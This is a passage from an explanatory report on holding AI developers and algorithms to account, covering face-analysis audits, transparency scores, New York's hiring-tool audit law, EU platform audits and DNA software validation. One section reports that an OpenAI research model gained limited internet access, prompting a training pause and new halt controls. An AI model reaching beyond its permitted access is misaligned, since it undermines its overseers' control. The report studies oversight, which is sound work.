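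In these cases, scrutiny is necessary but not sufficient, because someone must also be able to penalise the company. Kun contrasts AI with industries in which companies can't refuse scrutiny. Makers of networking equipment submit to compatibility tests because customers won't buy a WiFi hotspot that doesn't work with their devices. Car makers submit to vehicle inspections because the law requires it. Kun thinks neither the market nor the law is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable in the same way.

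Some scrutiny of models is necessary, but how much is worthwhile remains an open question. A legislator could insist that somebody test whether each new frontier model will help with weapons, and still think that researchers would do more good by reading Halden's contracts than by writing another benchmark of how polite its models are.

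## Do developers change course when faults are made public?

In 2010 Google stopped giving its own health service the top search result after a researcher publicised the practice, although nobody fined the company or ordered an audit. If developers usually reacted this way, publicity alone could largely hold them to account. The best evidence that publicity can have this effect comes from face-analysis software in 2017 and 2018, because researchers tested the same products before and after naming the companies that sold them.

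### Three products, tested twice

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. The products came from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++.

In some existing collections of test photographs, only about 5% of the faces had darker skin, so a product could fail on all of them and still get about 95% of the collection right. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from photographs of parliamentarians in six countries. Slightly under half were women, and slightly under half had darker skin. In May 2017 they ran the photographs through all three products, using the same access as any paying customer, and counted errors separately for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men. The products were wrong about lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time,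 but IBM's was wrong about more than a third of darker-skinned women.

The researchers then followed a practice from computer security, in which people who find a flaw warn the company privately before telling the public. In December 2017 they sent all three companies a version of the paper that did not name any of them. The New York Times published the names in February 2018.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

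| Company | Named in the first study? | Error rate, May 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | No test | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | No test | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their overall error rates also fell by about 6 to 8 percentage points, so they didn't have to make the software worse for anyone else. Microsoft and Megvii nearly eliminated the problem on this test, but IBM's product still misjudged about one darker-skinned woman in six.

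IBM had published a much lower error rate of its own, about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of photographs. But it had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas the outside researchers counted every answer. Both figures could be accurate, but a customer who used every answer would have seen an error rate about five times as high as the one IBM published.

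### What the comparison can't settle

Amazon and Kairos are a weak control group for judging whether naming the other three companies made the difference, because nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's software in 2017. Their error rates might have halved by the following summer or not changed at all. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't say how quickly these two products were improving.

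The researchers didn't choose the companies at random. They picked the original three partly for their market share. They added Amazon after reports that it was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos because it had publicly responded to the first study, which hadn't named it. If publicity about competitors also pushes a company to improve, comparing Kairos with IBM will underestimate the effect of publicity.

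The three named companies also got several things at once: a private warning, a description of the fault, bad press and the knowledge that their competitors had the same problem. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the paper and only two weeks after the New York Times article. It must have started work before the article appeared, so the private warning may have mattered more. But IBM also knew the paper would be published, and it might have found a warning that nobody planned to publish easier to ignore.

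Some of the improvement might be specific to the test. The researchers hadn't given the companies the photographs, but the published paper explained how to assemble the same collection. A company could have tuned its software to official portraits of politicians without making it much better on other kinds of photographs, such as a blurry one of a teenager.

Still, I think the study is good evidence that exposure helped. The largest improvements were for the group it had highlighted, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned it when they announced their new versions. Three companies also fixed the same neglected fault within seven months, which would be quite a coincidence if exposure had played no part.

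### From better software to fewer sales

Making software better at guessing gender doesn't make other kinds of face software accurate. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. IBM tried to fix its data by building a more diverse collection from photographs on Flickr, but the people in them had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

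The companies made larger changes after the police murder of George Floyd in 2020 and the protests that followed. IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. Microsoft later said it would retire software that guesses a person's gender, age or emotions, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a review by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. The League links the commitments on police sales to Floyd's murder and growing opposition to biometric surveillance.

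*Gender Shades* contributed to that opposition. Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to the FBI and other agencies. But the companies corrected the error rates in months, and limited sales only after more than two years and a mass protest movement. Correcting the errors cost them little, since a more accurate product is easier to sell, while limiting sales meant giving up customers. People who object to police scanning faces at all also gain nothing from better accuracy.

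### Which audits had consequences

*Gender Shades* is unusual among academic audits. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic studies and couldn't identify a clear effect for most of them. They found better results from audits done outside academia, and considered journalists' audits the most effective. The table gives examples from their review.

| Auditor | What the auditor examined | What followed |
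| --- | --- | --- |
| Journalists | Facebook's tools for targeting advertisements | A Justice Department settlement made Facebook stop using one of the tools for housing ads |
| Civil liberties groups | An algorithm that cut welfare payments to people with developmental disabilities in Idaho | A court stopped the cuts |
| Foxglove, a campaigning legal non-profit | An algorithm that assigned grades to British school-leavers | The authorities reversed the grading |
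| Regulators | TikTok's use of children's data | Britain's data regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million |
| Consultants | HireVue's hiring software | HireVue announced changes, but only after a formal complaint to the Federal Trade Commission |
| Academics | 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset for training image software | The dataset's creators withdrew it |

One explanation for the difference is that many academics stop once they have measured the fault. Among studies of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of the abstracts mentioned some form of bias but only 14% mentioned accountability. Authors rarely demanded a specific change, and some worked for the companies whose systems they were studying. Campaigners and journalists put more effort into finding the people harmed and publicising the results. Birhane and colleagues also found that audits had more effect when auditors named their target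 and made specific demands.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to academics. The reviewers collected academic papers by searching conference proceedings, so they found obscure work as well as famous studies. For journalism, they looked mainly at ProPublica and The Markup, which they chose for their prominence. A random sample of newspaper stories about algorithms would presumably include many that changed nothing. Academic work may also take years to have an effect, and the sample ended in 2022.

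In the Idaho, Facebook and TikTok cases, the change came because a court or an agency could order someone to stop or pay, not because of publicity. The British grading algorithm belonged to a public authority, which had to answer to courts and elected politicians. The withdrawn dataset is closer to a case of publicity alone, but its creators had much less to lose than a company that withdraws its main product.

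### Scoring what developers publish

The longest-running evidence on frontier developers concerns what they disclose. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on. Companies earn one point for each item they adequately disclose, up to 100. The items include the size of the training data, the cost of the model and how the company tested for risks. The latest edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

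| Edition | Companies | Average score | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers gathered public information themselves |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports, which could include new disclosures |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Researchers introduced new and often stricter questions |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the Index's history. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. Elon Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. OpenAI's score fell 14 points from the previous edition, Meta's fell 29 and that of the French developer Mistral fell 37.

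Only part of the 17-point fall in the average score could come from companies becoming more secretive. Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the 2025 edition raised the standard for several questions and added others. The set of companies also changed. Without the four companies scored for the first time, the 2025 average rises to about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. Stricter questions probably account for some of the rest.

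Other evidence suggests that companies became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Some also stopped disclosing information they used to provide. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these.

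Being scored can make a company publish more. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. Wan and colleagues report that the 2025 edition led some companies to describe for the first time how they protect a model's weights from theft. But the pressure seems to weaken once a company has avoided an embarrassing score. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but see little reward for a high one, though xAI was apparently willing to accept even a low rank.

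Customers may put more pressure on developers than the ranking does. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products. A bank might insist on knowing what data a model was trained on before using it to answer customers, whereas someone who wants help writing a speech is unlikely to ask. Selling to businesses can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

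The Index describes an earlier generation of models, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and came out weeks before California's disclosure law took effect. The next edition should show whether a legal duty to publish improves scores more than a ranking did.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024, but nobody had to check whether the companies kept the commitments.

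*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on evidence from documents they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

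A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company could have excellent server security without describing it. Some signatories also had little reason to protect model weights because they mostly didn't build models. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments had any effect, since a company might already have been doing everything it promised.

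Vague wording also made the promises hard to check. For example, companies had agreed to "empowering trust and safety teams" without saying what powers those teams would have. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilling them, and that companies publish a report about six months later on what they did. They also suggest different promises for different kinds of company.

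### Documents or conduct

Both studies measure documents, and a company's documents can improve while its conduct stays the same. Suppose Halden publishes a policy protecting whistleblowers. It earns a point on the Index even if its managers ignore the policy and push out the first engineer who uses it. A developer that protects whistleblowers well but publishes no policy gets no point.

The two sets of scores also rank companies very differently. OpenAI came first in the White House study but scored only 35 on the 2025 Index. IBM scored zero for protecting weights in the White House study, then came first on the Index a year later. Both results can be right because the studies covered different questions at different times, but a higher score doesn't by itself show which company is more careful. The two projects also aren't independent, since Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

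The White House study is weaker support for the theory of proxy compliance than it first appears. Burnat and Davidson cite it as consistent with a gap between what companies visibly report and how they perform, but showing such a gap would require measuring performance as well. Wang and colleagues, who conducted the study, deliberately used only what the companies had published and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis.

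The 2025 Index scores show how little an outsider could check. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Three published evidence that their safeguards worked, and none provided enough detail for someone else to repeat those tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a high test score could come partly from a model having seen the answers.

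Although the face-analysis studies are small, this makes them more useful than either set of scores. Raji and Buolamwini read what IBM had published about its software, but they also ran the photographs through it again. Outsiders can retest a chatbot in a similar way, but they can't retest a model that a developer uses only internally, or check who has access to its weights.

### The attack on Hugging Face

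Sometimes an incident exposes a fault before researchers do. In 2026 OpenAI was involved in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The New York Times covered the story on 3 September. The Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI legislation, calls it "the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face" in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The article says news of the attack alerted the world to the urgent need for safeguards on powerful models.

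The public wouldn't necessarily have learned of the attack from an official report. The rules then in force in California and the EU required developers to report serious incidents to officials, and California's rules didn't cover every attack on another company's computers. If the attack exposed personal data, ordinary data-breach laws might also have required Hugging Face to notify the people affected.

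The publicity can't have contributed much to the state audit laws. Illinois had already enacted its audit requirement in July, and the Transparency Coalition says state lawmakers had started working toward outside audits before the incident. News of an attack may still make such laws easier to defend, particularly when a bill in Congress could replace them.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35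 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

The immediate cause of the September pause was an event inside OpenAI's own research, not a critical article or a bad score. Coverage of the Hugging Face attack earlier that month may have made managers quicker to stop, but a company that finds a research model online has good reasons to stop even without press coverage. Separating the two motives would require internal emails and meeting minutes, which outsiders rarely see. The description of the new controls also comes from OpenAI. Readers have to take the 35-second figure on trust, though an auditor could test it by ordering a halt and timing it.

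### Information from people who leave

Staff can tell the public things that neither a model's behaviour nor a company's documents reveal. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and public attention to the risks of AI surged.

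David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Researchers score safety reports like these, and state laws now require them. Someone in Robinson's position can compare the published version with the drafts and with what colleagues say in meetings. Readers see only the published version, so if Robinson was right about the culture, they could have missed the problem even after studying every report.

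People with similar access can reach different conclusions, though. The same Center for AI Safety newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, yet considered current models low-risk. Coxon and Hubinger both thought the danger was serious, but Hubinger stayed. A resignation deserves attention as evidence that an informed person was worried enough to give up a job, but it doesn't establish that the company did something wrong.

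Such a warning can also be hard to act on. A regulator can't fine OpenAI for a broken culture. But if a former employee revealed that a particular risk assessment had left out a failed test, California's attorney general could compare the assessment with the test logs, because state law prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

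## What happened where audits became a legal duty

Journalists, researchers and departing employees expose a fault only if they happen to come across it. A law can require every company to commission an audit and publish the result, whether or not anyone has complained. New York City was the first place in the world to do this for commercial algorithms, with a law on hiring software that took effect in July 2023. The European Union now requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and American crime laboratories have to test DNA software before using it on real cases. Illinois won't require audits of frontier developers until 2028, so for now these older requirements are the best guide to how mandatory audits work in practice.

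### How the New York law works

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", software that helps screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website. Employers have to notify candidates ten business days before using the tool, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a public page from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

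The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is the share of its applicants that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group selected most often. In an example in the Rules of the City of New York, a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combined groups such as Asian women.

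Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that a hiring tool must meet. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination and is worth investigating. But an employer whose tool selects white applicants at twice the rate of Black applicants can comply with Local Law 144 by publishing the ratio of 0.50. Other discrimination laws would still apply, though a different agency enforces them.

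The ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool finds good employees. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00. Nor does the law require auditors to check for age or disability discrimination. In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which involved software that automatically rejected older applicants. An auditor could have calculated every ratio that New York requires without detecting the age discrimination.

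The employer decides whether the law covers its tool. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgement. Suppose two banks rent the same screening program. One bases 60% of its decision on the score, so it needs an audit. The other bases 30% on the score and 40% on an interview, so it doesn't. An applicant can't see these weights, and the law gives her no formal way to challenge a bank's conclusion that it doesn't need an audit.

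The city put the duty on employers because it has no power over software companies based elsewhere. But most employers rent their tools from vendors, so they and the auditors they hire usually lack direct access to the training data or the workings of the model.

### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports what applicants could find a few months after the law took effect. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. They checked what the students found and emailed the employers, which turned up two more audit reports.

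In total they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report.

The researchers could not call any single missing report a violation, so their findings don't show that about 95% of those 267 employers were breaking the law. They list seven possible explanations. The employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have an audit and be keeping it private. It might have sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents somewhere the students didn't look. Some of these are lawful and others aren't, and an outsider can't tell which one applies to a given employer.

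The researchers call this "null compliance". The violation rate among the 267 employers could have been anything from zero, if none of the silent ones used a covered tool, to about 95%, if they all did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company posted an audit with a disclaimer saying it didn't think its tool was covered.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80. The tools may have been fair, but the researchers think it more likely that employers with bad results didn't publish them. In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools fall below 0.80, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. At least one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.80 for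 two groups, though it might have stopped using the tool.

Employers have a good reason to behave this way. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. Publishing a ratio of 0.60 could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. A lawyer might therefore advise an employer to risk the fine, particularly if nobody seems likely to impose it.

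The law was also supposed to help applicants avoid unfair tools. Students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 pages or more, and none of the reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The study can't show how common the problem is outside professional jobs. Because the students didn't apply, it also missed any notices that employers sent only after receiving an application. But a real applicant would have had just as much trouble finding a report before applying.

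At least one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs because of the law, although it still used them elsewhere. The law did not require anyone to publish selection rates for the decisions that people then made instead.

### How two unfair results can average out

The rules let auditors combine data from several employers, so even a published ratio of 1.00 may be weak evidence about the employer that published it. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants.

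| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 for women |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 for men |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each employer's ratio is far below 0.80, but both can post the pooled figure. The ratios could be this low if, for example, one employer set the tool to look for construction experience and the other for nursing experience. The pooled ratio is a correct average for the tool, but it would mislead a woman applying to Employer A about her chances.

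Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-302 Data Requirements* limits when an employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data. ADP TotalSource (2026), a provider of human resources services, explains that the employer must either have given the auditor data from its own use of the tool or never have used the tool. Employers A and B would both qualify once they had given the auditor their own data.

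This condition does little to prevent averaging when the pool is large. Suppose Employer A adds its 200 applicants to data on 20,000 others, half of them women, from whom the tool selected 40% of each sex. The pooled ratio for women is 4,030 ÷ 4,050, or 0.995. It would still be 0.99 if Employer A had selected no women.

Pooling has a legitimate purpose, because a small firm's own ratio can change sharply with one decision. If a firm has five male and five female applicants and selects two men and one woman, its ratio is 0.50, but selecting one more woman would have made it 1.00. The rules could account for this by requiring larger employers to publish their own ratio next to the pooled one. Sharing was already common at the time of *Null Compliance*, which found only 13 different reports among the 18 employers.

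### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have resolved some of this uncertainty by asking employers what tools they used. In June 2025, its commissioner told the City Council that the department "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". According to *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department had received no new resources for the law and few complaints. She described its approach as "education-first".

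That December, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reported that the auditors found the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. The auditors also made test calls to complain through 311, the city's public phone line, and 75% of them never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

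The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells such audits, so it benefits from stricter enforcement. The state auditors counted problems, not companies, and called them potential violations because they were not judging individual cases. In its own review, the department had not used its enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help, though both were available.

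Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified the 32 companies as having published audits. That makes the result more worrying, because the department's review covered only employers that had at least tried to comply and left out all those that had published no audit. The state auditors showed how an agency might look for those employers by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that use or sell hiring tools.

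*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that the law does allow this and that the department rarely tried. The department blamed a lack of resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But it had little chance of seeing such evidence with two complaints and a review limited to employers that had posted audits.

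The department agreed to adopt ten of the state auditors' thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, consult the technology office and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. But it did not agree to the steps most likely to reach employers that had published nothing. It declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, and it wouldn't commit to fully investigating the potential violations the auditors had found.

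### A new commissioner, and a state that dropped the audit

New York's enforcement may now become stricter. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over the department in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, says that he has more money, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities. In an autumn speech, he emphasised enforcing existing laws against technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

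More staff would help the department with the failures the Comptroller found, such as lost complaints and careless reviews. The added staff could also demand records from employers that have posted nothing. But if an employer shows that its software counts for slightly less than an interview, the department will have to accept that the rules don't cover the tool. Meanwhile, New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

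Connecticut based its law on New York's but left out the audit. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants and employees the name and purpose of a tool and what personal data it analyses, as Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement to give the core reasons for an unfavourable decision. But courts may consider an employer's testing for bias when someone sues for discrimination.

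This could give Connecticut employers a stronger reason to test than New York employers have for publishing their results. A Connecticut employer that finds and fixes a ratio of 0.60 can use that work in its defence, whereas a New York employer that publishes the same ratio mainly helps people who might sue it. But Connecticut employers can keep their tests private until someone sues, so applicants may never learn which employers didn't test.

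### How auditors tested the platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of scope. The European Commission designates the very large platforms that the strictest rules cover. Each must have an independent audit every year, and a platform such as YouTube can't decide for itself that this duty doesn't apply.

Testing the algorithms has been the harder problem. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which came out in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three, and KPMG audited TikTok. The table shows how the auditors approached three of the act's requirements.

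| Requirement | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users can change how the platform chooses what they see | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| No advertising based on profiling to users the platform knows are minors | Said they had validated how YouTube sorts minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors |
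| No targeting of advertisements with sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation | Checked that advertisers could choose only from approved options | Noted that a contract assigned responsibility for the data | Tested whether the system blocked banned keywords |

These methods test different things. Suppose a 14-year-old tells Instagram that she is 19. If the auditor defines a minor as someone who says she is under 18, Instagram can treat her as an adult and pass. YouTube's auditors considered whether the platform could recognise minors from several kinds of data, which is closer to the purpose of the rule. But a reader can't tell how often YouTube misjudged whether a user was a minor.

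If the word "diabetes" is blocked in advertisements, an advertiser can still reach people with diabetes through their interest in glucose monitors. An auditor who tests only the list of banned words won't discover this.

The auditors of Facebook and Instagram used nearly identical wording and reached the same conclusions for both, though people use the two platforms differently. TikTok's auditors were the most open about what they didn't know, writing that "we could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommendation systems. TikTok got a negative conclusion, while YouTube got a positive conclusion without published statistics to support it. An auditor who admits uncertainty can therefore make a client look worse than its competitors, and the platforms choose and pay their auditors.

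The method comes from financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents and code, interview managers and check that a control works on the day they look at it. That suits an invoice approval procedure, which usually works the same way from month to month. But a recommendation system keeps learning from new data, so a setting that changes the feed in March may have little effect by June.

Auditors can't always rely on the platform's own explanations either. Solarova and colleagues cite research which found that TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment.

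Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add tests with simulated users, which would measure what a platform does rather than what it describes in its documents. An auditor could create accounts for teenagers and for young adults with the same interests, have both watch videos for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and count the advertisements related to those interests.

Solarova and colleagues would be too quick, though, to conclude that the platform is profiling minors if the teenagers don't see significantly fewer such advertisements than the adults. With only a few accounts in each group, a large real difference could fail to reach statistical significance. The platform could also show an advertisement for a game next to a video about gaming without profiling the viewer. The auditor would need enough accounts to detect a difference, and some new accounts with no viewing history for comparison.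 Simulated users are also less varied than real ones, as the researchers acknowledge.

They could read only the public versions of the audits. The confidential annexes may contain better evidence, but researchers and users can't read those either.

The audit reports go to the Commission, which can use them to start enforcement. Solarova and colleagues studied how the auditors worked, and they don't trace any fine or decision to an audit. In TikTok's case, the Commission opened proceedings without waiting for the audit, and KPMG gave no opinion on the protection of minors because those proceedings were under way. This left the public without an independent view on one of the most important duties in the act while the Commission investigated.

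### DNA software that met the standard

In forensic science, judges put pressure on laboratories to audit their software well. If a swab from a shoe contains DNA from several people, an analyst may use a program to calculate a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if he didn't. The developers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories used it and that it had featured in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

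A laboratory has to test such a program before using it in real cases. The relevant national standard, ASB 018 (2020), is meant to make each laboratory find out which kinds of DNA sample the software handles reliably, so that analysts know when not to use it.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines five of these audits, all of STRmix, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Florida and Maryland. Where the standard was ambiguous, the paper uses the interpretation most favourable to the laboratory. It concludes that all five audits could count as compliant, but none had used the software's errors to rule out any kind of sample.

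Analysts have to estimate how many people contributed to a sample and enter that number into the software, and a wrong estimate can be an important source of error. In an audit by New York City's laboratory, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people, and some of those errors led the software to miss true contributors. The Florida and Maryland laboratories entered the correct number when they tested accuracy, so their tests measured how well the program works when the analyst knows how many people contributed, which an analyst with a real crime-scene sample doesn't.

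The laboratories also seldom defined failure in advance. In Maryland's tests, up to 1.3% of the results for people who had not contributed DNA wrongly pointed to them, and up to 16% of the results for true contributors wrongly pointed away from them. The report described this performance as expected, but the laboratory had not set an error rate above which the software would fail. One of New York's reports described false matches as "not a failure of STRmix". Another said that trained analysts would recognise certain errors, although nobody had tested whether they did.

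The wording of ASB 018 makes this possible. It tells laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of entering the wrong number of contributors. A laboratory can do these in separate experiments without measuring how an incorrect number of contributors affects accuracy. The standard also defines validation as testing against "predetermined specifications", but doesn't require the laboratory to write any down.

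These omissions matter because judges use the audits. In two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories had tested. In a third, *U.S. v. Anderson*, the judge counted compliance with forensic standards in favour of admitting the evidence. A judge can therefore exclude results if an audit clearly states the range tested. If it doesn't, the judge may learn only that the laboratory followed a standard, which makes the evidence sound more reliable than the audit showed.

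Jin and colleagues looked for the weakest audit the standard would allow, and a strict inspector might have rejected some of the five. Three were older than the standard, and only Maryland's claimed to comply with it. Perhaps 100 such audits exist, but the researchers found only these five in the public repository. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this software, which gives them useful experience and a professional stake in the debate. None of this weakens their main point about the standard's wording, which anyone can check by reading the standard.

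### Summaries of training data

California and the EU also require developers to disclose what they trained their models on, but no auditor checks these disclosures. California's Training Data Transparency Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" covering twelve subjects, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary".

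The early disclosures are vague. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's Californian summary of its training data, which lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A novelist can't tell from this list whether OpenAI trained a model on her book, because the list would be just as accurate if the company had used every novel on the internet or none.

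Developers have reasons to be vague about their training data. Copyright owners have sued several of them, and a precise list could help the next plaintiff, much as a low impact ratio could help a rejected job applicant sue. xAI has challenged California's law in court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and speak against its will. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

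Orr argues that even a complete list of contents wouldn't be enough, because readers also need to know why developers chose the data. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run programs that collect web pages, and outsiders don't know how these programs decide which pages to collect first. Research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-connected English-language sites from established institutions. A speaker of a smaller language might learn more from the collection rules than from a list of a billion pages.

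The novelist, though, wants to know whether the data includes her book. A service could tell authors this without the developer publishing the whole collection, but someone would still have to check that the service searched the data actually used in training. With the present summaries, outsiders can compare the broad types of data that companies say they use and see whether a company has left any of California's twelve questions unanswered, but they can't test whether the answers are true.

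### Scope, standard, access and enforcement

Each of these duties has a different weak point.

| | Who must comply | Standard | What people can examine | Who can act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
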